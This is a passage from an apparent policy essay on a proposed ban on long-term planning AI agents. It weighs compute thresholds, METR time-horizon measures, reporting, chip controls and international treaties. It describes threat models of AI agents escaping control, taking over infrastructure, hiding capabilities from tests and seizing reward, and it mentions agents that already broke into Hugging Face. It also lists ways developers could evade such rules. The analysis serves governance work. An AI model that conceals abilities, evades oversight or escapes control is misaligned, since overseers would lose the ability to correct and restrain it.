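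The rival tests would treat this model differently. Osogami would let a company sell the model if it stopped after the permitted number of actions. The filings he describes lead to a decision about deployment, so they might not stop the developer from training the model on much longer sequences. Boddy and Joseph's probes could in principle reveal whether the model now persists beyond the job it has been given, which the training records can't show. Under Aguirre's proposal, the developer would need approval before training began, even if it called the product a coding tool, because the underlying model is still general.

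The 2024 definition does not specify a time limit, so which systems it covers would depend on the limit a legislature chose. If the limit were 30 days, the coding model would be lawful, and so would a model trained on 29-day projects.

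## How capable is too capable

The capability threshold keeps harmless planners, such as the forestry scheduler, outside the 2024 ban. Officials have to apply it before the system exists, so they can't measure what the system can do.

### The "dangerously capable" test

Experts list the capabilities that an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what resources would produce an agent with those capabilities. The law would treat any LTPA trained with that level of resources as "dangerously capable" and forbid developers to build it. The article, as quoted by Osogami, describes these systems as "trained with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities".

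Because of the word "potentially", a developer cannot exempt its agent by showing that tests found none of the listed skills. The tests may have failed to elicit a skill, or the agent may have hidden it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the threshold should be the amount of computation at which people "can't rule out the possibility" that a planner could escape.

Other documents suggest what the list might contain. The 2023 US executive order on AI included the ability to evade human control through deception in its definition of a risky model. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan*, its March 2025 advice to the White House, named long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and the subversion of controls. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. He wants to restrain any system that could cause a catastrophe, could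 substantially help to build one that does, or could be modified to do either. His list would include a model that only speeds up AI research, even if it never escaped human control itself, because it could help to build a dangerous successor.

The estimate also depends on the world outside the agent. Cohen said that people might make a world in which escape takes more intelligence, or might "sleepwalk into a world" in which systems barely smarter than humans could escape. A threshold that was right for a society with well-defended computers could be too high for one that let agents run its banks and power stations.

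Cohen wants the estimate to cover how a model was trained as well as the resources used, so the law could allow a model trained purely by imitation and prohibit another trained with the same computation. For the hybrids that companies sell, the law would have to count both the imitation stage and the RL stage. If it counted only RL, a developer could get most of the model's ability from imitation and stay under the limit.

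The article sets no number. In the interview, Cohen imagined people being confident that nothing trained with less than "10 to the 20 something" FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation) was a real risk. He then corrected himself to "maybe 10 to the 30 something", depending on the next few years, and called the measure crude.

10^30 operations is ten thousand times as many as 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10^26 operations would keep 10,000 chips busy for about a year, and 10^30 would keep a hundred million chips busy for as long. Cohen was speaking loosely, and his remark is better evidence that nobody had done the estimate than of where he would set the limit.

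### The figures in law and policy

Governments have chosen numbers, though for milder purposes than a ban.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, so the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its plans, security measures and test results to the government | Rescinded by President Trump |
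| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely before it starts training | Vetoed by the governor |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27, or 10^20 FLOP per second when running | Nobody may train or run the model | Proposal |

Only Aguirre's figure would trigger a prohibition. He gives it as one example of how a limit could work, under "Compute accounting technical details" in the appendices to his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The figure would apply to every kind of model, including those that only imitate.

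According to Heim and Koessler, no model had officially reached the American threshold by July 2024, but one available in Europe was reported to have passed the EU's, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above the EU's too. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Osogami estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that started there and kept up with the trend would have reached Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 two years later, so a leading company could plausibly be training near that ceiling now.

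### Are the numbers arbitrary?

AI researcher Sara Hooker points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no government has explained why it chose a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a larger or smaller one. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, get worse with scale but already occur in models far below either threshold.

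She also argues that size is a poor guide to ability. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because parameters and computation are different quantities. By a common rule of thumb that Osogami cites, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-fragment of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a large one trained on little. Still, Hooker attributes much of the improvement in small models to better data and training methods, which a count of operations would not measure.

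An arbitrary number can still be useful, as with speed limits or the voting age. Her more damaging claim is that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Under the EU's rule, a bad prediction means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. But the 2024 rule depends entirely on the prediction, because its experts must say how much computation might produce an agent that nobody has seen.

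Cohen and Hooker both accept that AI capabilities are hard to predict, but they draw opposite conclusions. Hooker infers that any threshold is likely to be in the wrong place. Cohen would ban systems if their escape can't be ruled out, so worse predictions lead to a lower threshold and more bans on harmless systems. His position is coherent, but it gives a regulator no obvious place to stop lowering the threshold, and at some point the loss of potential medicines or software would outweigh a very remote risk.

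Hooker's remedy is a threshold that moves automatically to a chosen percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. The percentile makes sense for deciding whom to inspect, but in a ban it would lower the limit every year, whether or not any model was dangerous. If the law forbade anything above the 95th percentile, next year's models would all fall within this year's limit, so their 95th percentile would be lower. An agent's rank among its contemporaries also doesn't show whether it is capable enough to escape.

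### How fast a threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an improvement of roughly two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. Barnett, who also draws on later estimates, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The table shows how each rate would reduce the computation needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

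| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the capability needs 10^25 FLOP | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last figure is about how much computation a single A100 does in 17 days. Barnett warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows whether such a high rate could continue for three years, and I would not base a law on it. But two years is a short time for a legislature, and even at threefold a year, a threshold would be off by a factor of nine by then.

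The middle of the range has the most support. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.83-fold gain in efficiency per year. In other fields of computing, algorithms typically take one to two years to achieve the same halving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and found a higher but broadly consistent rate.

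The erosion may partly depend on growth in the size of training runs, which a ban would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help mainly at large scale: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, efficiency improved quickly because training runs were getting bigger, and a cap on their size would slow the improvement. The evidence is extrapolated from smaller experiments, so regulators shouldn't count on this effect.

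Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure, and the agency in Aguirre's proposal could move the limit in either direction. Heim and Koessler thought the American figure needed a review at least every couple of months. A limit of 10^26 that fell threefold a year would drop below the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B after about ten months. It would then be illegal to train a new planner with as much computation as Meta had already used, without disaster, to train a model anyone can download. The lower limit would make sense because newer methods would get more out of the same computation, but it would be hard to explain to the companies affected.

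Lowering the limit also brings in smaller developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP of computation costs about $70 million, and found that the price of computation halves roughly every two years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of the same capability to $1 million in about three years. They see a dilemma, because as methods improve, keeping safety constant would mean regulating more universities and start-ups. Some of their reasons to raise a threshold, such as the burden on small firms, matter little if the danger is permanent loss of control. Another reason, that society may get better at coping with a given level of capability, does matter for the 2024 rule.

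Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also objects that a threshold gives developers one more reason to use less computation. Heim and Koessler reply that this is a poor way to evade the law, because a developer who cuts computation generally gets a weaker model. Their reply holds if methods stay the same. A company may not bother to invent more efficient methods just to avoid paperwork, but it would have a much stronger reason to if a ban would otherwise leave it without a product.

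### Computation after the main training run

A model can become much more capable with little additional training computation. Developers first pre-train it on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it with further examples or RL. According to Heim and Koessler, these later improvements can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, while fine-tuning typically uses about 1 per cent of the pre-training total. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP in total might therefore perform like an unimproved model trained with 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

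Heim and Koessler would nevertheless count only pre-training, partly because the rest is small and partly because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They suggest that regulators instead leave a margin of about a factor of ten. That is reasonable for a notification rule, but it leaves out RL, the stage that matters most for the 2024 proposal. The EU's law is a better guide on this point, because its recitals count all the computation used to improve a model before release.

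Distillation creates a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with relatively little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as a way to stay under a threshold. Aguirre's accounting addresses this in principle by adding the large model's training compute to the small model's total. But it does not count trial models that developers train and then discard, so a developer could still use a lot of uncounted compute learning how to train the final one.

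Then there is inference compute. While it runs, a model can write out a long chain of reasoning, produce a hundred answers and keep the best, or search through many sequences of moves. Each of these can make it considerably more capable without changing its training total. A limit on inference compute looks like the natural companion to a limit on training, but Osogami gives four reasons why it would not be enough for advanced agents:

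1. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. The relationship varies with the reasoning method, the difficulty of the task and the model.
2. Many copies can run in parallel, which raises the chance that one finds a dangerous loophole, as it also does under his own action limit.
3. Nobody can say exactly where one run ends. An agent may store its results, and another may pick them up later and build on them.
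4. An agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and running. It can find a good plan by an expensive search and then retrain itself to carry out the whole plan in one step.

Aguirre's limit caps the speed of computation at 10^20 FLOP per second, regardless of how long the agent works, so it doesn't require defining a run. But that speed is equivalent to about 320,000 A100s working on one system. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, so most users of a dangerous model would never come near the cap.

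Barnett is less worried than Osogami about reasoning at run time. If reaching a dangerous capability by reasoning takes an enormous amount of computation, only large data centres could do it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those under his scheme. The main difficulty for this reply is Osogami's point about agents that keep learning. An agent might do the heavy computation once in a large data centre, absorb the result, and afterwards run anywhere with little computation. Experiments could show how much ability a model can absorb this way, and therefore whether a training threshold also needs an inference limit.

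### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms but still defend thresholds. Training compute predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risks. Each of these predictions is imprecise, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a threshold based on it mostly picks out companies that can afford lawyers. No capability test has all of these properties, because there is nothing to test until training is under way.

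Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter. A model above the compute threshold would get the regulator's attention, and evaluations of what it can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. The EU's AI Act roughly follows this pattern, and it lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Heim and Koessler say compute alone should generally not decide which safeguards a company must adopt, and that stricter rules call for higher thresholds.

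By that standard, the 2024 proposal relies too heavily on the threshold, because it attaches the strictest possible consequence to a crude measure and leaves out the evaluation that would correct the measure's mistakes. Two things reduce the conflict. The proposal covers only LTPAs, so it would not ban a very large imitator or protein model. Heim and Koessler also make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a handful of rich companies. A ban could qualify for that exception at first, but less and less as the limit fell.

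The remaining disagreement is about when to evaluate. An evaluation after training comes too late to enforce a rule against building a model. A regulator could evaluate the strongest model below the limit and use the results to decide whether to move the limit. Osogami's step-by-step reasoning about actions applies here too, so a good record at 10^24 FLOP would justify a move to 10^25. It also has the same weakness, since a new training method could increase ability sharply without any increase in computation.

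### Could a measured time horizon replace compute?

METR's task time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how much an agent can do by itself. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, records how long the people took, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result is in hours of human work, which legislators would understand more easily than compute thresholds written as powers of ten.

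METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to separate the best models. That limit is about two working days, well short of the months or years that the 2024 proposal is concerned with.

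Models would also soon exceed a limit written in hours. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The scale built by Ho and colleagues implies a doubling every four or five months. At those rates, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a full working month in about ten to seventeen months.

Ho and colleagues offer a possible way past the ceiling. They found that a model's general ability, as they measure it, accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, so a regulator could estimate the horizon from other benchmarks. They extrapolated to a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. An estimate with a range that wide would carry little weight in court, and they derived their formula from models whose horizons were a few hours at most.

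The name "time horizon" can also mislead, because a task time horizon is not a planning horizon. A task time horizon measures how much work an agent can finish, in human hours. A planning horizon is how far ahead the agent counts the consequences of its actions. The forestry program looks eighty years ahead but would fail every one of METR's tasks. A fast agent that optimizes only for its score this evening might finish a month of human work this afternoon. A ban on systems with a task time horizon above 100 hours would cover the fast agent but not the forestry program, regardless of their goals.

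So METR's measure can't replace the definition of a long-term planner, but it could help set the capability threshold. The 50 per cent success rate is a questionable choice for that purpose. An agent that succeeds one time in ten at a two-month plan to seize its company's accounts would have a measured horizon much shorter than two months, but its owners would still want to know about the risk. A developer that wants a low figure might also make little effort to get the model to perform well in testing.

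In its advice to the White House, METR recommended formal standards for how and when developers measure long-horizon autonomy, but it has not proposed a legal limit on time horizons. It also recommended that the government consider tying reporting and outside oversight to the scale of a training run, and security and internal controls to measured capability. This split is close to Heim and Koessler's.

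The most useful evidence for the 2024 rule may come from agents that have already escaped, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. If officials knew how much computation went into the unreleased model behind most of those agents, and how much of it was RL, they would have an actual data point for the estimate that Cohen's method requires. They would learn this only if developers had to report it.

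## Reporting, production controls and enforcement

Officials can enforce a ban on building these agents only if they learn of a project before the developer finishes it. Cohen and colleagues therefore pair their ban with mandatory reporting and production controls. In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen also mentioned "other machinery for trying to make this more enforceable" but did not describe it.

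Following one project through the rules shows what that system would have to do. Apart from the two instruments, the details of this example are inferred and the numbers are illustrative.

### One project from start to finish

A developer wants to sell the agent from the first example, which manages a whole company. It pretrains a model on human text with 10^26 FLOP, which takes 100 days on its chips. It then plans to put the model in charge of thousands of simulated firms, run each one for six simulated months, and use RL to strengthen whatever behaviour preceded high profits. This stage would take another 10^24 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, which Heim and Koessler give as the typical share for fine-tuning. RL on such long exercises could well take more. The legislature has banned LTPAs trained with more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and it counts any score that covers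 more than 30 days as long-term.

| Stage | Lawful? | What the developer would report | What officials could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Yes, because the model only imitates | Computation, data, location of the chips, who can copy the weights | Chip purchases, power use, cloud contracts |
| Writing the business simulator and scoring program | Probably | The planned RL run and the period that each score covers | The scoring program, and any trials on small models |
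| RL on the large model | No, from the first update | Nothing that would make the run lawful | Whether the chips are running the code that the developer reported |

The pretraining run is lawful despite its size, because Cohen would "give a pass" to systems that are basically pure imitations of people. Officials would still need a report on it, since they have to know the total computation when the RL stage begins and would have few other ways to find out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which two of the 2024 authors co-wrote and which appeared the same month, makes a related point. It notes that the organisations building frontier systems have significant access to the information needed to reduce the risks.

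The executive order that Trump rescinded was an early form of mandatory reporting, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Reports under the 2024 rule would also have to state the period over which the developer scores the model's results.

### The day the project becomes unlawful

The project most plausibly becomes unlawful at the first RL update to the large model. Until then, the simulator is ordinary software that a business school might use to train human managers, and RL trials on small models stay under the threshold. After that update, the developer is using more than the permitted computation to select behaviour by its results over six months. A legislature could punish preparation too, as criminal law does with conspiracies, but the government would then have to prove what the developer intended to do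 with the simulator.

The RL stage would take one day on the chips used for pretraining. An inspector visiting monthly would probably miss it, so the developer would have to give notice before starting RL on any model above the threshold and wait for an answer.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes a procedure that could be adapted for the 2024 rule. The developer obtains an authorisation for a training run, and the regulator checks periodically, partly through routine inspections, that the run matches its authorised scale, data and operations. If a model already equals the best existing model a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve much further, the regulator's board can force a pause. Under the 2024 rule, no official could authorise the business agent, but a power to pause would still be useful during pretraining. Officials might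 notice that an imitator was turning out far more capable than planned and pause the run before anyone retrained the model to pursue profit.

### What could follow a breach

If the developer runs the RL stage anyway and an employee reports it a week later, officials can stop the chips and seize the model, but they can't be sure they have every copy. Barnett calls verifiable model deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett is mainly concerned with proving deletion to a rival state. A domestic regulator has search warrants and can question employees under oath, which helps, but nobody can prove that no engineer kept a copy.

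Barnett thinks that if a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, the response should at least include monitoring the developer's computers and surveillance to stop the weights from being moved elsewhere. The developer in the example could therefore face years of inspection after one day of unlawful training.

Penalties would have to be large enough to deter companies. California's SB 53, a transparency law, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP of computation would cost about $70 million, so a company could treat a $1 million fine as a small additional expense. The Sanders-Casar bill's penalty of 20 years in prison would be harder for executives to ignore, but it might also discourage a company from admitting a mistake, such as finding that a program it thought scored 20 days of results actually rewarded a year of them. A sensible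 law would treat prompt confession much more leniently than concealment.

### What the chips reveal

Production controls focus on chips because chips are physical, expensive and scarce. But the 2024 rule depends on a run's purpose, which may not be clear from chip use.

Barnett hopes for monitoring that can distinguish training from inference without being overly invasive. Current mechanisms are prototypes and demonstrations, and he wants them to withstand attacks by states. Even a perfect version would not be enough in the case of the business agent. RL alternates between inference, when the model acts in the simulated firms, and updates to the network. If the developer changes the scoring program to count profit after six months instead of after one afternoon, the chips still do much the same kind of arithmetic. An official with only power readings and chip logs might work out that a large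 model was undergoing RL, but not that it was learning to plan for the long term.

Officials could read the training code. The decisive fact is in one fairly short program, and many employees would know about it. Barnett suggests mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials would also need to check that the program they read is the one that ran. They could do this by repeating a random stretch of the training run from a saved version of the model and comparing the results.

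That reply is convincing for a company that cooperates grudgingly, but less so for one that disguises the horizon, for example by scoring short exercises with a program that predicts profit years ahead. The inspector would have to understand what the prediction means, and a regulator might struggle to hire enough people who can. Boddy and Joseph's proposed probes would not help, because they don't measure how far ahead a model plans.

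Regulators could also restrict AI without considering its purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. An inspector would only have to establish how much computation a run used. But the ban would also cover the pretraining run and any other model above that threshold that only imitates people or predicts proteins. Cohen's rule would leave far more AI legal, so officials would need to know far more about each project.

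### Starting from somebody else's model

Another developer might download a model with public weights instead of pretraining its own, then train it on the same six-month business exercises. This training would use 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the legal limit. If the law counts only the computation that each company uses, the project is legal, although the finished agent may be as capable as the first developer's.

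A legislature can fix the wording by counting the computation already used to train the model toward the total, but finding violators is harder. The draft treaty, as Rahman describes it, sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning and requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip. At the speed Heim and Koessler give for the older and slower A100, ten A100s would perform 10^23 operations in about a year. A small firm could therefore exceed the fine-tuning limit without having to register its equipment.

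Such a small run might not achieve much. It can bring out abilities that the downloaded model already has, but it has little computation left for teaching new ones. The risk of exempting imitators depends largely on how easily retraining can unlock their hidden abilities, which Cohen was unsure about. If it is easy, every powerful imitator is most of the way to being a banned agent, and the regulator can only police the last step, which takes the least computation. If it is hard, Cohen's exemption adds little risk. Barnett would stop the pretraining of any sufficiently capable imitator, because somebody could modify it.

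Controlling the weights would be a compromise between the two. Cohen and colleagues want strict controls on the resources needed to build an LTPA, and a capable imitator's weights are arguably such a resource. The law could then allow the company to train the imitator and sell access to it, but not to publish its weights. Cohen defended a similar restriction in the 2024 interview when discussing California's vetoed SB 1047. Academics objected that the bill would harm open models, which they use in research. He considered some of that resistance legitimate, but replied that only models with a substantial risk of critical harm would be affected, and compared publishing those to releasing pathogens into the wild so that people can study them.

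The ban can't be applied to models that have already been released. Barnett considers it practically impossible to stop thousands of people from running a model they have downloaded if it fits on an unmonitored cluster, and he thinks a frontier model very likely would. Each public release therefore reduces what the ban can prevent. Stopping only large companies from building a dangerous planner would achieve little if a hobbyist could turn the best public model into one.

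### Splitting the work or moving it abroad

Developers can also divide a training run among many small sites, each below the size that owners must report, and have the sites exchange updates over the internet. Rahman estimates that a run like this could reach 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take $3.8 billion, roughly 120 times as much, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a normal run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, usually with pessimistic assumptions.

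Those numbers make splitting a frontier pretraining run a poor strategy for nearly everyone. That is less reassuring for the 2024 rule than for a general cap on training, because the developer in the example can pretrain lawfully and has to hide only the RL. The RL is much smaller than the pretraining, and Rahman considers it easier to distribute. He recommends tracking chips, forensic accounting, encouraging whistleblowers, and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, since a large model has to fit in memory while it trains. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent evader might disguise them.

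The simplest way for a developer to evade the rule may be to pretrain its model openly at home, send the weights to a subsidiary in a country without the rule, and do the RL there. A terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to transfer over a 100-megabit connection. Legislators could make the parent company liable for its subsidiaries and treat the weights as a controlled export. This would deter a company that wants to keep selling at home, but not employees who resigned and started a new firm abroad. Barnett is somewhat reassured that few people can push the frontier forward, since a government would find it hard to recruit them secretly. But more people can probably train an existing model on business exercises than can invent a better one.

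### If rivals do not follow

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that if the US government wanted to prevent other countries from building these agents, it could restrict their access to the necessary resources. Or it could sign treaties that required them to adopt similar measures, and verify that they complied.

Restricting resources is easier now than it may be later. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a few suppliers make the specialised equipment and memory those factories need. Barnett reports that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. He suggests requiring chips to prove their location to work, and selling remote access to chips instead of the chips themselves. Smuggling and legitimate sales already make restriction harder, because a government has much less control over chips that have already been sold.

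Export restrictions don't constrain a rival that already has the chips. Scher and colleagues, who want AI development to stop, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. These estimates are the strongest numerical evidence against a purely national ban.

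The disadvantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the estimate concerns a pause on all frontier development, while the 2024 rule would leave American companies free to build imitators and other systems outside its definition. If the reward-seizure argument is right, a rival that builds the banned agent would also end up with a system it can't control. But a government that rejects the argument will still see an advantage in building the agent, which would endanger everyone else whether or not that government was mistaken. Countries that accept the argument therefore have more reason to seek a treaty than countries that reject it have to sign one.

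Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If so, the six months would be an underestimate. But the effect would weaken as Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

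### What verification could offer

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's research agenda, describes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments restrict dangerous AI work on demand, and a "Halt", an international moratorium that would use it. Governments that disagree about whether to stop could still agree to build the switch. The agenda compares this route with three others: an American national project to win the race, a light-touch approach like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. MIRI favours the Halt but acknowledges that it would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

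Much of the agenda consists of about 400 questions. One is how governments can monitor the computers they know about well enough to ensure that nobody uses them to break a Halt. For the 2024 rule, that question is more urgent than how to find hidden computers, because the rule's most likely violators are well-known companies with well-known data centres.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using supply records, compulsory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would have to move any large group of chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The coalition would also restrict research that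 makes training more efficient, because the limits on computation would otherwise lose their effect. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also expect that it will not be adopted soon, because the political will does not exist.

Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for such intrusive inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. This supports the claim that rivals can accept inspectors, but it is less useful for deciding what inspectors should look for. They can recognize a missile by sight, while a prohibited training run may differ from a permitted one by a few lines of code. If monitoring fails to earn trust, Barnett's last resort is to shut down the chips and let inspectors from rival states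 confirm that the power is off. Anyone can check that, but it also ends the lawful uses that a narrow ban was meant to protect.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, relies on openness. The United States and China would prohibit rapid leaps in capability driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 rather than within a few years. Developers would publish what they do in the data centres where they train frontier models, including their training methods, but data centres that serve customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every party could check the others. Plan A estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large sites that countries could declare. It puts the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the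 cost of each new data centre.

| | 2024 rule | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No building of capable LTPAs | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and limits on research | No runaway progress through automated AI research |
| What checkers must learn | The purpose and time span of the training, and its computation | How much computation each run uses | Whether developers publish what they really do |
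| The example's pretraining run | Lawful | Unlawful | Probably lawful, with its methods public |
| The example's RL run | Unlawful | Unlawful | Perhaps lawful, with its methods public |

Plan A would do the most to reveal agents with long planning horizons, since a rival's engineers could read how a developer scores its agents. However, it would not ban such agents, and its enforcement standard is looser than the 2024 rule needs. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, which eases the worry that a cheat will take the lead. Cohen worries that one sufficiently capable agent will escape, which even the second-best agent in the world might manage, so the undeclared 1 per cent of computing power matters much more on his view. Barnett also warns that there can be enough untracked chips for a large training run even when their share is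 small.

To deter cheating, Plan A would let each side destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal, if the deal collapsed. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres in third countries, where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. It is hard to imagine a government paying for a data centre on those terms today. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something similar, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

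### Interim steps and the politics of late 2026

Cohen thought his rule might not be politically feasible right away, and in 2024 he suggested two smaller measures. One was export controls on relevant hardware, aimed at countries with which reliable diplomacy seemed unlikely. The other was more transparency about big companies' safety tests, required by law if necessary.

Neither reporting requirements nor export controls come close to a ban. Published test results can't show that an agent is safe if it recognises the tests, but they could show how often models do so. Export controls are an interim step that gives governments more time, but they can complicate treaties because China is both the main target of US controls and the country Washington most needs as a partner in verification. A government could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections.

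The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in 2026 that develop both measures. They include tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, better government visibility into chip sales, and laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The institute also recommends that a consortium of government and industry develop verification technology and build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. Such a centre would be a good place to test whether anyone can detect the time span of an RL run, which nobody has demonstrated.

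The institute is wary of broad slowdowns because advanced AI could bring faster growth and new cures. It wants governments to define in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, then steer computing power and staff away from that research if developers cross a threshold. It also fears that a government caught unprepared would respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres. Supporters of the 2024 rule could accept most of this as preparation, but they would object to waiting for a threshold that officials can recognise, since they doubt the warning would come in time.

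Support for slowing down has grown inside AI companies since 2024. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would support managing the pace. Accepting a ban on the long-running agents their companies hope to sell would be a much larger commitment.

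President Trump has refused to go even that far. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then vowed never to "stifle" AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026; Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Without American support, a ban could hardly reach the companies it mainly targets, and neither proposed treaty could take effect.

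Yet his government also agreed to regular talks with China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the talks followed Trump's summit with Xi Jinping and came with a channel for discussing AI incidents. The Institute for Progress recommends using them to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for periods of rapid progress. Neither side would have to promise to slow down, so this is probably the most the current administration would accept. A shared definition of an incident could come first. Bengio asked for one, along with a common reporting system, when he addressed the UN Security Council the same week.

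Bengio's main demand, a much larger one, was for an agreement that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, arguing that their own choices created it. This argument is persuasive for companies that could all slow down together, but a single company or country that slows down can't make the others do the same, which is why he also wants international agreements.

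The "safe to train" requirement in Bengio's treaty would put the business agent's developer in much the same position as the 2024 rule does. The developer would have to convince the experts before the first RL update, and test results alone would not be enough. But under the treaty it could still apply, whereas under the 2024 rule it would have to wait for the law to change.

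## What developers could still build

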